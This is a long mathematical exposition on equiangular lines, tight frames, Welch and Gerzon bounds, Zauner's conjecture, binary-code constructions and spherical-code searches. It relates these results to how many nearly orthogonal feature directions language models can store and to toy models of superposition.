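The proof of the Welch bound holds with equality only if the Gram matrix has d equal nonzero eigenvalues and all absolute overlaps are equal. The eigenvalues add up to N, so each of the d nonzero ones must be N/d. If U is the d × N matrix whose columns are the vectors, the Gram matrix is UᵀU. The d × d matrix UUᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it is N/d times the identity. For any vector x, this means that

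⟨u₁, x⟩² + … + ⟨u_N, x⟩² = (N/d)·|x|²

A set of unit vectors with this property is a unit norm tight frame. Such a set covers all directions equally, and it recovers any x from its inner products by the same formula as an orthonormal basis, apart from a factor of d/N:

x = (d/N)·(⟨u₁, x⟩u₁ + … + ⟨u_N, x⟩u_N)

N unit vectors in d dimensions form a tight frame if their squared overlaps with any unit vector x add up to N/d. The pentagon is a tight frame, and so is any union of orthonormal bases. If x is one of the frame vectors, its squared overlap with itself is 1, so its squared overlaps with the others add up to N/d − 1. In an equiangular tight frame these N−1 squared overlaps are equal, so each is (N−d)/(d(N−1)), the square of the Welch bound. For example, the six lines through opposite vertices of an icosahedron give six vectors in three dimensions. Each has a squared overlap of 1/5 with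 the other five, and these add up to 6/3 − 1 = 1.

Every equiangular tight frame of N vectors in d dimensions, with N greater than d + 1, has a partner frame of N vectors in N−d dimensions. Multiplying the Gram matrix by d/N gives a projection of rank d. Subtracting it from the identity gives another projection, of rank N−d, whose off-diagonal entries again have equal size. Rescaling this second projection gives the partner's Gram matrix.

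### Gerzon's limit

In d dimensions there are at most d(d+1)/2 equiangular lines, whatever their common angle. To prove this for N lines, we can replace each line's unit vector u with the matrix uuᵀ, as in the derivation of Welch's bound from Rankin's. The inner products of these matrices are squared overlaps, so they are 1 for a matrix with itself and ε² otherwise. Their Gram matrix is (1−ε²)I + ε²J, where J is the matrix of all 1s. Its eigenvalues are all at least 1−ε², which is positive, so the N matrices are linearly independent. They lie in the space of symmetric d × d matrices, which has dimension d(d+1)/2, so N is at most d(d+1)/2.

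For complex vectors, the matrices are Hermitian, meaning each entry is the complex conjugate of its mirror image across the diagonal. Such a matrix has d real numbers on the diagonal and d(d−1)/2 complex numbers above it, which together amount to d² real numbers. The limit for complex vectors is therefore d², which *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames* (Fickus, Jasper and Mixon, 2026) calls Gerzon's bound.

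A set that reaches Gerzon's limit also meets the Welch bound. Its matrices form a basis, so some combination of them, with coefficients c₁, …, c_N, equals the identity. Taking the inner product of both sides with the j-th matrix gives

(1−ε²)c_j + ε²(c₁ + … + c_N) = 1

for every j. The coefficients must all be equal, which makes the set a tight frame. The common overlap is then 1/√(d+2) in the real case and 1/√(d+1) in the complex case.

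### How many real lines fit

Sets of equiangular lines in real space rarely reach the limit. In *On the Existence of Algebraic Equiangular Lines*, Van Loo and Oggier (2026) note that the maximum in four dimensions is 6 lines, while the limit is 10. They also cite a result that 1/ε must be an odd integer if there are more than 2d lines, which rules out reaching the limit in most dimensions.

The condition comes from the eigenvalues of S, the matrix of signs of the overlaps, with zeros on the diagonal. The Gram matrix is I + εS. With more than 2d lines, more than half of its eigenvalues are zero, so more than half of the eigenvalues of S equal −1/ε. If −1/ε were irrational, S would have another eigenvalue repeated equally often, because its entries are integers, and the two together would exceed the total number of eigenvalues. So 1/ε is rational, which makes it a whole number because S has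 integer entries, and a further step shows that it is odd.

Above three dimensions, a set can therefore reach Gerzon's limit only if d + 2 is an odd square, so the candidates are d = 7, 23, 47 and so on. In seven dimensions the limit is 28, and the 28 distinct rearrangements of the vector (−3, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) reach it. Each has squared length 24, and the inner product of any two is 8 or −8, so the overlaps are ±1/3. The vectors have eight coordinates, but the coordinates always add up to zero, so the vectors lie in a seven-dimensional space. In 23 dimensions, the record of 276 lines also equals the limit, with overlaps of ±1/5.

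The table gives the maximum for some dimensions. The values come from the history in Gossett, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Classification of equiangular lines with fixed angle arccos(1/(1+2√2))*, and from Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu (2026), *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18–20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds*.

| Dimension d | Most equiangular lines | Gerzon's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
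| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 28 | 28 |
| 14 | 28 | 105 |
| 18 | 57 | 171 |
| 19 | 72 | 190 |
| 20 | 90 | 210 |
| 23 | 276 | 276 |
| 41 | 276 | 861 |
| 43 | 344 | 946 |

In November 2026, Djaljapayan and colleagues, working with OpenAI's GPT-6, proved the maximum number of equiangular lines in 18, 19 and 20 dimensions. These were the last unknown values up to dimension 41. Sets of 57, 72 and 90 lines were already known, but the best published upper limits were 59, 74 and 94. A September preprint had lowered the limit for 19 dimensions to 73.

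The proof for 18 dimensions first determines the overlap between lines. Since 57 is more than twice 18, the overlap must be 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 or the reciprocal of a larger odd number. An overlap of 1/3 allows at most 34 lines, and overlaps of 1/7 or less are below the Welch bound for 57 lines, so the overlap must be 1/5. Rescaling the vectors to squared length 5 makes every inner product between vectors on different lines 1 or −1. Djaljapayan and colleagues take both vectors on each line and shift them all by the same amount to get points of a lattice. This lattice fits inside one of a short list of exceptional lattices in 24 dimensions, and exact computer calculations show how many such pairs of points each can hold.

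### Lines at a fixed angle

The number of equiangular lines grows much more slowly if ε stays fixed as d increases. Choose one unit vector on each line and draw a graph with a vertex for each vector and an edge between any two whose overlap is −ε. Let A be the adjacency matrix of the graph, with 1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere. Dividing the Gram matrix by 2ε gives

λI − A + J/2, where λ = (1−ε)/(2ε)

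This matrix can have no negative eigenvalues and must have rank at most d. To fit many lines into few dimensions, we want as many zero eigenvalues as possible. Suppose A is the adjacency matrix of c separate copies of a connected graph with κ vertices and largest eigenvalue λ. Each copy contributes one zero eigenvalue to λI − A, which therefore has rank c(κ−1), and adding J/2 raises the rank by 1. So cκ lines fit in c(κ−1) + 1 dimensions.

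Jiang, Tidor, Yao, Zhang and Zhao proved that this is the best possible in high dimensions. If κ is the smallest number of vertices that such a graph can have, then for all sufficiently large d the maximum is

κ(d−1)/(κ−1), rounded down

If no graph has λ as its largest eigenvalue, the maximum is d plus a term that becomes negligible relative to d. For ε = 1/3, λ is 1 and the graph is a single edge, which gives a maximum of 2(d−1) lines. For ε = 1/5, the graph is a triangle and the maximum is 3(d−1)/2. For ε = 1/11, the graph has six vertices, all joined to one another, and the maximum is 6(d−1)/5.

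"Sufficiently large" is a serious restriction. Ge and Liu (2026), in *New bounds for equiangular lines and Balla's conjecture*, state the original condition as d > 2^(2^(Cκ/ε)) for some constant C. Igor Balla reduced this bound to 2^((1/ε)^(Cκ)). When 1/ε is an odd integer, Balla and Matija Bucić lowered it further, to 2^((1/ε)^20), which has about 2 × 10²⁰ digits at ε = 1/11. The formula probably holds in much lower dimensions. At ε = 1/5 it holds from 185 dimensions, and the maximum number of lines stays at 276 between 23 and 185 dimensions.

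Another of Balla's theorems shows that, in every dimension d, if 1/ε is an odd integer q, the number of lines is at most the larger of 2d and (q²−1)(q²−2)/2. The second expression equals 28 for q = 3 and 276 for q = 5, which are the sizes of the two sets that reach Gerzon's limit. Balla conjectured that the exact high-dimensional formula could replace 2d for any ε that has a suitable graph. Ge and Liu proved the conjecture for two further angles but found infinitely many angles for which it is false.

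In 4,096 dimensions, Balla's theorem allows at most 8,192 lines whose pairwise overlaps all have size ε = 1/11. If overlaps may take any value between −1/11 and 1/11, greedy selection guarantees about 180 million vectors. Requiring all overlaps to have the same size therefore rules out almost all large sets. For still smaller overlaps, the maximum is only slightly larger than the d lines of an orthonormal basis. At ε = 1/19, Djaljapayan and colleagues prove that it is exactly d + 7 in 49, 50 and 51 dimensions.

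### Complex lines and Zauner's conjecture

For complex vectors, by contrast, Gerhard Zauner conjectured in his 1999 doctoral thesis that d² equiangular lines exist in every dimension d. Physicists call such a set a SIC, because it describes a quantum measurement that determines the state of a system from the fewest possible outcomes.

Zauner also proposed that one can generate all d² lines from a single vector by combining two operations. The first shifts every coordinate by one place, moving the last to the front. The second multiplies the coordinates in turn by 1, ω, ω² and so on, where ω = e^(2πi/d). In three dimensions, (0, 1, −1)/√2 works. The second operation turns it into (0, 1, −ω)/√2 and (0, 1, −ω²)/√2, up to an overall phase, and the shifts give three versions of each of these three vectors. Any two of the resulting nine vectors have an absolute overlap of 1/2, which is the required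 value 1/√(d+1) for d = 3.

The conjecture is now proved. Marcus Appleby, Steven Flammia and Gene Kopp had shown in 2025 that it would follow from two other statements. For each d above 3, they write down a matrix that satisfies nearly all the equations for a solution but is not Hermitian, so it does not correspond to an actual line. They call the resulting set a ghost. If the entries of the matrix are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, replacing them with other roots of the same polynomials can preserve the equations, just as replacing √2 with −√2 does. The right replacement turns the ghost into an actual solution. The two statements are an identity, which shows that the ghost satisfies its equations, and a part of the Stark conjectures in number theory, which shows that the right replacement exists.

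Danylo Radchenko and Campbell Wheeler proved the identity in *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms I* (2026), writing out the main case. Appleby, Flammia and Kopp then gave a full argument for all cases in *The twisted convolution identity and ghost r-SICs from finite quantum dilogarithms* (30 September 2026), but they still list the replacement as missing. Van Loo and Oggier write in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)* (4 October 2026) that *Stark Units for Real Quadratic Fields and Reciprocity Laws* supplied the replacement and so completed the proof.

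Fickus and colleagues prove that no complex equiangular tight frame in d dimensions has more than d² − d + 1 but fewer than d² vectors. An internal OpenAI model found the original argument. In three dimensions, there are frames with seven and nine vectors but none with eight. Ruling out eight previously took a heavy computer algebra calculation.

A construction by James Singer reaches the lower edge of the gap whenever d−1 is a power of a prime. Let N = d² − d + 1, and choose d remainders modulo N such that every nonzero remainder is the difference of exactly one ordered pair of them. For N = 7, the remainders 0, 1 and 3 work. For each j from 0 to N−1, form a vector with coordinates ω^(js)/√d, where s runs over the chosen remainders and ω is now an N-th root of 1. Squaring the overlap of two different vectors gives a sum in which each nonzero difference appears once, and the sum equals (d−1)/d²,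 the square of the Welch bound.

The proof of the gap starts by removing one vector from the frame and projecting the others onto the space perpendicular to it. Let H be the Gram matrix of the rescaled projections. Because the original overlaps all had the same size, the squared sizes of the entries of H depend linearly on their real parts. The matrix of squared sizes, K, and the matrix of real parts, R, therefore have the same eigenvectors. K is an (N−1)×(N−1) matrix of rank at most (d−1)², so it has at least N − 1 − (d−1)² zero eigenvalues. Each corresponds to a nonzero eigenvalue of R, and when N is below d², each of these has a partner among the other nonzero eigenvalues of R. Since R has rank at most 2(d−1), N ≤ d² − d + 1.

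### Packing subspaces

Evidence against a purely linear picture of features suggests that some properties may need a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. In 1996, John Conway, Ronald Hardin and Neil Sloane studied how to spread such subspaces apart. They represented each m-dimensional subspace by the matrix that projects onto it, and measured how close two subspaces are by the trace of the product of their matrices. The trace is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and m for identical ones. For m = 1, it is the squared overlap of two unit vectors.

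Subtracting m/d times the identity from each projection gives a symmetric matrix with trace zero. All these matrices have the same length, so they are points on a sphere in (d−1)(d+2)/2 dimensions. Rankin's bounds then apply as they did to lines. Among N subspaces, some pair must have a trace of at least

m²/d − m(d−m)/(d(N−1))

which for m = 1 is the square of the Welch bound. With more than d(d+1)/2 subspaces, some pair must have a trace of at least m²/d. This is the orthoplex bound, extended from lines to subspaces. Rankin's limit of twice the dimension also shows that at most (d−1)(d+2) subspaces can keep every trace at or below m²/d.

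In four dimensions that limit is 18, and a set of 18 planes reaches it. Six of them are spanned by pairs of coordinate axes. Any two of these six have trace 1 if they share an axis and trace 0 if they don't. For lines the limit is too high, since it would allow 18 lines with overlaps of at most 1/2, while the polynomial bound d(d+2)/2 allows only 12.

In their work on Zauner's conjecture, Appleby and colleagues also construct ghosts of sets of d² equally spaced subspaces for certain pairs of dimensions. If the Stark conjectures hold, these ghosts can also be turned into actual sets. The first case with subspaces larger than lines has 121 three-dimensional subspaces in 11 complex dimensions.

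### Vectors from binary codes

Much larger sets are possible if overlaps can differ from pair to pair. A binary codeword of length d can be written as a unit vector with coordinates ±1/√d, and two codewords that differ in h places then have overlap 1 − 2h/d. A binary code therefore gives an almost-orthogonal set if every two codewords differ in close to half of their places.

Let d = 2ⁿ and label the coordinates by the n-bit strings. Any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each string gives a unit vector, with entry 1/√d where the rule assigns 0 and −1/√d where it assigns 1. There are d linear rules, each of which takes the parity of a fixed subset of the bits. Two different linear rules disagree on exactly half of the strings, so their d vectors form an orthonormal basis.

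Adding the same quadratic rule Q, such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, to every linear rule flips the signs of the same coordinates in all d vectors, so the result is another orthonormal basis. The overlap between a vector from the basis for Q and one from the basis for Q′ depends on the sum of their rules. For Q = x₁x₂ and Q′ = 0 in four dimensions, the products of matching coordinates have signs +, +, +, −, so the overlap is 2/4. In general, if the quadratic part of Q + Q′ has full rank, meaning that a change of variables turns it into x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … with every variable used once, each pair of variables contributes a factor of 1/2, and the overlap is ±2^(−n/2) = ±1/√d. Bases with this property are called mutually unbiased.

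A symmetric n × n table of 0s and 1s, with 0s on the diagonal, records which products each quadratic rule contains. If two tables had the same first row, their sum would have a row of zeros and could not have full rank. The first entry of that row is always 0, so there are 2^(n−1) possible first rows, and a set of quadratic rules whose pairwise sums all have full rank can have at most d/2 members. In 1972 Anthony Kerdock found sets of this size for every even n. With the standard basis added, they give d/2 + 1 mutually unbiased bases whenever d is a power of 4, and the d(d+2)/2 vectors in these bases reach the polynomial bound. In four dimensions, the rules 0 and x₁x₂ together with the standard basis give 12 vectors with overlaps of 0 and ±1/2.

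Kerdock's bases also give large sets of real equiangular lines. The construction uses only the d/2 bases that come from quadratic rules and adds one new coordinate for each basis, equal to d^(−1/4) for every vector in that basis and zero for all other vectors. Two vectors in the same basis, which were perpendicular, now have inner product 1/√d, the same size as for vectors from different bases. If we choose signs so that the first coordinate of every original vector is positive, all the new vectors also satisfy a common linear equation, which removes one dimension. The result is d²/2 equiangular lines in 3d/2 − 1 dimensions.

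Dominique de Caen first found sets of this size in 2000. They contain 2(D+1)²/9 lines in D dimensions, a little under half of Gerzon's limit. Starting from d = 4,096, the construction gives 8,388,608 lines in 6,143 dimensions, with overlap 1/65. Balla's theorem allows at most 8,918,976 lines at that angle, so the set is within 6% of the maximum. The number of lines can grow quadratically here, rather than linearly as it does for a fixed angle, because the overlap shrinks as the dimension grows.

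### What fits in 4,096 dimensions

Kerdock's construction works in 4,096 dimensions because 4,096 is the sixth power of 4. Each of its 2,048 rules gives one basis, and adding the standard basis makes 2,049, which together reach the polynomial bound at an overlap of 1/64.

In 1975, Delsarte and Jean-Marie Goethals extended Kerdock's construction to even larger sets by weakening the condition on the rules, so that the rank of Q + Q′ could fall short of full rank by 2 or more. Each drop of 2 in the rank doubles the largest overlap and multiplies the number of vectors by d/2.

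Polynomials of higher degree give a third kind of set. The coordinates are labelled by the elements of the finite field with d = 4,096 elements, and each polynomial of the form ax + bx³ + cx⁵ + ex⁷ gives one vector, because the trace of the field turns each value of the polynomial into a 0 or a 1. The overlap of two vectors is the average of signs determined by the difference of their polynomials. A theorem that André Weil proved in the 1940s limits the absolute value of this average to (degree − 1)/√d, which is at most 6/64 here. Each of the four coefficients can take 4,096 values, so the set has 4,096⁴ vectors.

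The table compares these sets with random ones and with what greedy selection guarantees, calculated from the exact areas of the caps.

| Set in 4,096 dimensions | Number of vectors | Largest overlap | Worst pair in a random set of that size | Greedy guarantee at the same overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerdock, with the standard basis | 8,392,704 | 0.0156 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Delsarte–Goethals, rank 10 or more | 17.2 billion | 0.0313 | 0.15 | 22 |
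| Delsarte–Goethals, rank 8 or more | 35 trillion | 0.0625 | 0.17 | 16,000 |
| Polynomials up to degree 7 | 281 trillion | 0.0938 | 0.17 | 540 million |

The second set is also close to the largest possible, because the degree-6 polynomial bound at that overlap is 20.7 billion vectors. The last set has about 40,000 times as many vectors as the 7.1 billion that greedy selection guarantees at an overlap of 0.1. So in the dimensions of current language models, random directions can be far from optimal.

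The polynomial construction loses this advantage as the dimension grows. For a fixed overlap, the number of vectors it gives grows exponentially in √d log d, while the greedy count grows exponentially in d. In 16,384 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.1, polynomials up to degree 13 give about 3 × 10²⁹ vectors, but greedy selection guarantees 9 × 10³⁶.

### Other dimensions

The number of possible mutually unbiased bases depends heavily on the exact value of d. *Randomstrasse101* (2026) notes that two real ones exist only if there is a Hadamard matrix of size d, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular. For three, d must also be a perfect square. If the first basis is the coordinate axes, the vectors of the other two have coordinates ±1/√d, so the overlap between a vector from one and a vector from the other is a whole number divided by d. This overlap must equal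 1/√d, which is possible only if √d is a whole number. Neither 768, the dimension of the smallest GPT-2, nor 12,288, the dimension of GPT-3, is a perfect square, so each allows at most two real mutually unbiased bases.

Zauner's conjecture, now proved, gives a substitute for Kerdock's vectors in every even dimension d. A complex vector with d/2 coordinates is also a real vector with d coordinates, and the real overlap of two vectors is the real part of their complex overlap. The (d/2)² vectors of a SIC, together with their multiples by i, therefore give d²/2 real vectors. Each vector is perpendicular to its own multiple by i when both are treated as real vectors, and all other overlaps are at most √(2/(d+2)), which is about 1.4 times the largest overlap among Kerdock's vectors.

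In 768 dimensions, this method gives 294,912 vectors with overlaps of at most 0.051, nearly six times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. In a random set of that size, the largest overlap is about 0.24. In 12,288 dimensions, the same method gives 75 million vectors with overlaps of at most 0.013.

### Whether training could find such sets

These constructions do not show that a trained network arranges its features in the same ways. They depend on finite fields, exact signs or special numbers, and nothing in ordinary training selects for them. They also treat all directions alike, while the features of a language differ in how common they are and how often they occur together.

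A network might also gain little from exact constructions. Careful placement removes the few badly overlapping pairs but hardly changes the mean squared overlap. The vectors in Kerdock's bases form a tight frame, so their mean squared overlap is as small as possible, but for 8.4 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions it is only 0.05% below the mean for random vectors. If 20 features are active with strength 1 and random signs, a linear readout of another feature has a typical error of about 0.07 with either arrangement. Training that reduces average error would therefore barely favor the exact construction over random vectors.

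## Computer searches for well-separated vectors

The exact constructions exist only for special dimensions and set sizes. For other combinations, a computer can start from random vectors and push them apart by gradient descent. It calculates the overlap between every pair, adds up a penalty for each, moves all the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and rescales them to length 1. After a few thousand steps, the total stops falling. The quality of the final set depends heavily on the penalty.

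### A demonstration in 100 dimensions

A widely seen video from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown showed 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions whose pairwise angles all appeared to lie between 89° and 91° after optimisation. Grant Sanderson corrects this in the written version of the lesson, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024). A few pairs had ended up with overlaps near 1 or −1 because his optimisation barely penalised them, and they were hidden at the edges of the plot.

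The Welch bound rules out the original claim. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the largest absolute overlap must be at least √(9,900/(100 × 9,999)), or 0.0995, so some pair must be at least 5.7° away from perpendicular. Levenshtein's bound raises this minimum to 8°. If every angle is between 89° and 91°, absolute overlaps are at most 0.0175, and the Welch bound allows only 103 vectors.

There must also have been many bad pairs. The sum behind the Welch bound requires the squared overlaps to total at least 990,000, counting each pair twice. Pairs within 1° of perpendicular can contribute only about 30,000 of that. Even if all the others had overlaps of exactly 1 or −1, there would have to be at least about 480,000 of them, or about 1% of all pairs.

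According to Luisto, the code minimised the average overlap instead of the largest. If absolute overlaps are averaged, a hundred copies of one orthonormal basis give the lowest possible result, even though every vector then has 99 duplicates. Their average is 0.0099, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. No set can do better, because no absolute overlap exceeds 1, so each is at least as large as its square, and their total cannot be lower than the smallest possible total of squares. The hundred copies reach that minimum because they form a tight frame and all their overlaps are 0 or 1. Averaging squared overlaps has the same problem, since every tight frame minimises the sum of squares, and only powers above 2 favour spreading the overlap evenly.

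Sanderson and Sun also give some estimates by a viewer, Nick Yoder. He estimated that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion vectors if the angles between them may be as small as 85°. This estimate is safe, since greedy selection guarantees about 3 × 10²¹ such vectors. He also wrote that the range from 89° to 91° does not become interesting until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. This is too pessimistic, because the angles between Kerdock's 8.4 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions all fall within that range.

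### Penalties that approximate the maximum

Searches usually raise each absolute overlap to a high power and minimise the sum. At power 50, the push on a pair with overlap 0.10 is about 175 times the push on a pair with overlap 0.09, so the descent works almost entirely on the pairs with the largest overlaps. But the sum only approximates the maximum. There are 512 million pairs among 32,000 vectors, and the 50th root of 512 million is 1.49, so even a set that minimised the sum exactly could have a largest overlap up to 49% above the lowest possible.

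Higher powers follow the maximum more closely but are harder to compute with. The 50th power of 0.05 is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Luisto used a related penalty, the sum of 1/distanceᵖ over all pairs drawn from the vectors and their negatives. Raising p sped up the search until p reached about 16, after which the results got worse, most likely because of rounding. He also tried penalising only the largest overlap, or the few largest, but that didn't work very well.

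Another solution is to change the penalty during the search. Vahteristo (2026), in *New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver*, minimises

(1/β) · ln(sum of exp(β × overlap) over all pairs)

This exceeds the largest overlap by at most the logarithm of the number of pairs, divided by β. The solver starts with a small β, so that many pairs matter at once, and raises it in steps. It then shakes the points, lowers β and repeats. The repetition is important because a single descent at β = 100 typically left the smallest angle 2.6° below the best known.

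A set found in this way proves that at least that many vectors fit. But failing to find a better set doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have stopped at an arrangement that no small step improves, even though a very different one is better.

### Results in up to 4,096 dimensions

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran such searches in 13 dimensions from 32 to 4,096. The sets had 2,000 to 8,000 vectors, and up to 32,000 in 1,536 dimensions or more. Each search used a power between 40 and 60 and took 5,000 steps. For comparison, Guha also drew 1,000 random sets of each size and kept the one with the smallest largest overlap. The results fit two formulas:

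- random vectors: ε² ≈ 3.03 · ln N / d, with an average error of 1.3%
- optimised vectors: ε² ≈ 1.29 · ln(N/d) / d, with an average error of 7.9%

The constant for random vectors is lower than the 4 in the rough formula √(4 ln N / d), partly because that formula overestimates slightly and partly because Guha kept the best of 1,000 draws.

Luisto compared three methods on sets of 40 to 8,000 vectors in 32 to 2,048 dimensions. One sampled random vectors, another projected an orthonormal basis from a higher-dimensional space onto a random subspace, and the third minimised his distance penalty. For the first two, he generated twice as many vectors as he needed and discarded half. Discarding vectors this way mostly made the optimised sets worse. The overlaps in the optimised sets were also distributed differently. In low dimensions they gathered around two peaks, much as in an equiangular tight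 frame, instead of forming a bell curve.

The table gives the largest overlap among 8,000 vectors. The columns for random vectors and for Guha's search come from the fitted formulas.

| Dimension d | Random, best of 1,000 sets | Luisto's best | Guha's search | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.461 | 0.246 | 0.204 | 0.088 |
| 512 | 0.231 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 1,024 | 0.163 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.029 |
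| 2,048 | 0.115 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

In 2,048 dimensions, Luisto's best overlap is 1.8 times Guha's, so the results are not similar enough to be the weak evidence of a nearby mathematical limit that he suggested agreement between methods would provide. In 1,024 dimensions, any 8,000 of Kerdock's vectors have overlaps of at most 0.031, which is far below what either search found and close to the Welch bound. In 768 dimensions, the construction from complex equiangular lines gives 294,912 vectors with overlaps of about 0.05. Luisto had estimated that roughly 1,000 to 100,000 were achievable at ε = 0.1.

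### Why the ratio N/d appears

Guha tried many changes to the usual formula, and replacing ln N with ln(N/d) worked by far the best. With ln N, the average error on the optimised sets was 975%.

The Welch bound suggests why. If N is r times d, the bound on dε² is about 1 − 1/r, and Guha's fit gives dε² = 1.29 ln r. Both depend only on the ratio r, and both are zero when r = 1, as they should be, since d vectors can be exactly perpendicular. A formula in ln N instead predicts a sizeable overlap for d vectors, where a good search should find almost none.

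The fitted overlap is 1.34 times the Welch bound at r = 2 and 1.75 times at r = 8. At least some of this gap exists because the search misses better arrangements. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the fitted formula gives an overlap of 0.0255 and the Welch bound is 0.0146, but Kerdock's vectors achieve 0.0156.

### Extending the formula to larger sets

Solving the fit for N gives d·exp(dε²/1.29), which Guha treats as an upper bound on the number of directions available. For estimates about particular language models, Guha uses a version with four fitted constants, which has an average error of 5.4%. The two versions agree well on the sets that Guha generated but not on larger ones. At ε = 0.1 they give:

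| Dimension d | Fit with one constant | Fit with four constants | Greedy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 7.1 × 10⁹ |
| 12,288 | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

In 12,288 dimensions, the estimates from the fitted formulas differ by 25 orders of magnitude. The formula with four constants gives far fewer vectors than are provably possible, so it cannot be an upper bound. One of Guha's published estimates is also too low to be an upper bound. It gives 8 × 10¹⁵ directions in 8,192 dimensions at ε = 0.0996, but greedy selection guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁸.

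The fit with one constant may be wrong in a different way. For small fixed ε, its exponential rate is 0.77ε², but no known family of arrangements has a rate above the greedy argument's, which is about 0.5ε². The formula may be right, but a few thousand vectors cannot show it, because exponential growth only becomes important for much larger sets. In 4,096 dimensions, Guha's largest set has fewer than eight vectors per dimension.

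### Records in low dimensions

Searches can be much more thorough in a few dozen dimensions. Henry Cohn maintains a table of the best known spherical codes with up to 1,024 points in 3 to 32 dimensions. Mathematicians have proved that the best known code is optimal in only 26 of the table's 29,670 cases. Vahteristo improved 4,577 of the others without using symmetry or earlier solutions, after tuning the solver separately for each case.

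The best known lower bounds on kissing numbers have also risen, often with the help of AI. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, and that AI agents working together on a platform called EinsteinArena then raised it to 604. In 25 to 31 dimensions, the previous records came from PackingStar, a reinforcement learning system that treats filling in the entries of a Gram matrix as a game.

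| Dimension | Earlier record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 592 | 604 |
| 12 | 840 | 841 |
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 |
| 61 | 59,898,694 | 60,057,914 |

The record of 840 vectors in 12 dimensions had stood since 1971. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, found that some vectors in the known 840-vector arrangements could move continuously while the other 720 stayed fixed. They used these movements to choose starting points for an energy minimisation, which produced an arrangement of 841 vectors.

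In 25 dimensions, the geometry is simple enough to check by hand. PackingStar's arrangement starts with the 196,560 vectors of the Leech lattice, which have 25th coordinate 0, and replaces 496 of them with two copies each, tilted so that their 25th coordinates are h and −h. The two copies of a vector overlap by 1 − 2h², which must be at most 1/2, so h must be at least 1/2. PackingStar used h = 1/√3. Takhanov and Yun lowered h to 1/2, so the two vectors along the 25th axis also fit, because they overlap with the tilted vectors by at most 1/2.

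*Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, 2026) applies a similar lift to a lattice in 48 dimensions. The lift requires a large set of lines with absolute overlaps of at most 1/3, which is the two-sided condition. A random line from the lattice typically conflicts with about ten lines already in the set, so deleting a few lines at random and refilling barely enlarges the set. Kamenetsky's search instead makes exchanges, such as removing one line to insert two that conflict only with it. This enlarged the set from 7,077 lines to 7,193, more than twice the roughly 3,000 given by Guha's formula with one constant.

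These records provide little information about almost-orthogonal vectors in thousands of dimensions. Kissing arrangements allow overlaps of up to 1/2 and any negative overlap. Many of the new arrangements add only a few vectors to ones built from exceptional lattices, and such gains do not show how the maximum grows with dimension. The same searches also cannot simply be scaled up, because the 7.1 billion vectors that greedy selection guarantees in 4,096 dimensions at ε = 0.1 have 29 trillion coordinates and form 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

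## What small trained networks do with more features than dimensions

A computer search pushes vectors apart by penalizing their overlaps directly. Training a neural network to store many features in few dimensions instead penalizes errors in reading the features back, so overlaps matter only to the extent that they cause such errors. Elhage and colleagues studied a very simple network of this kind, and much of the later work starts from their model.

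### The model

The input x is a list of N numbers, one for each feature. Each number is nonzero with probability p, and is then a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a d × N matrix W, with d smaller than N, and tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network stores and reads feature i along the same direction, given by wᵢ, the i-th column of W. The columns can have any length, and a length near zero means the network does not represent the feature. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature.

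Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store 20 features of steadily decreasing importance in five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. A network without the ReLU does this no matter how often the features are active. When features were active less often, the network with the ReLU also stored less important features, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When features were active even less often, all of them shared dimensions.

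Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored two of them in perpendicular directions when p was 1. At p = 0.2, it stored four as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At p = 0.1, it stored all five in a pentagon.

### Why rare features share dimensions

Shi and colleagues work through the case of two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores the first and always guesses 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p. If it stores both in opposite directions, the stored number is x₁ − x₂, and the readouts ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are both correct unless both features are active. When both are active, both readouts are 0, so the expected error is 2p². Storing both therefore gives a lower error if p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network that stores only the first guesses the second feature's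 average instead of 0. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks, because inputs with a single active feature dominate when features are rare. With five features and p = 0.1, 33% of inputs have one active feature and only 8% have more. For equally important features that are active at strength 1, the loss from single-feature inputs is

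Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the error on the inactive ones. As in the pentagon example, the ReLU removes errors from negative overlaps, and a negative bias can cancel errors from small positive overlaps. The bias also lowers the output for the active feature, but longer vectors make up for this. The one-sided condition therefore describes this loss better than the two-sided one.

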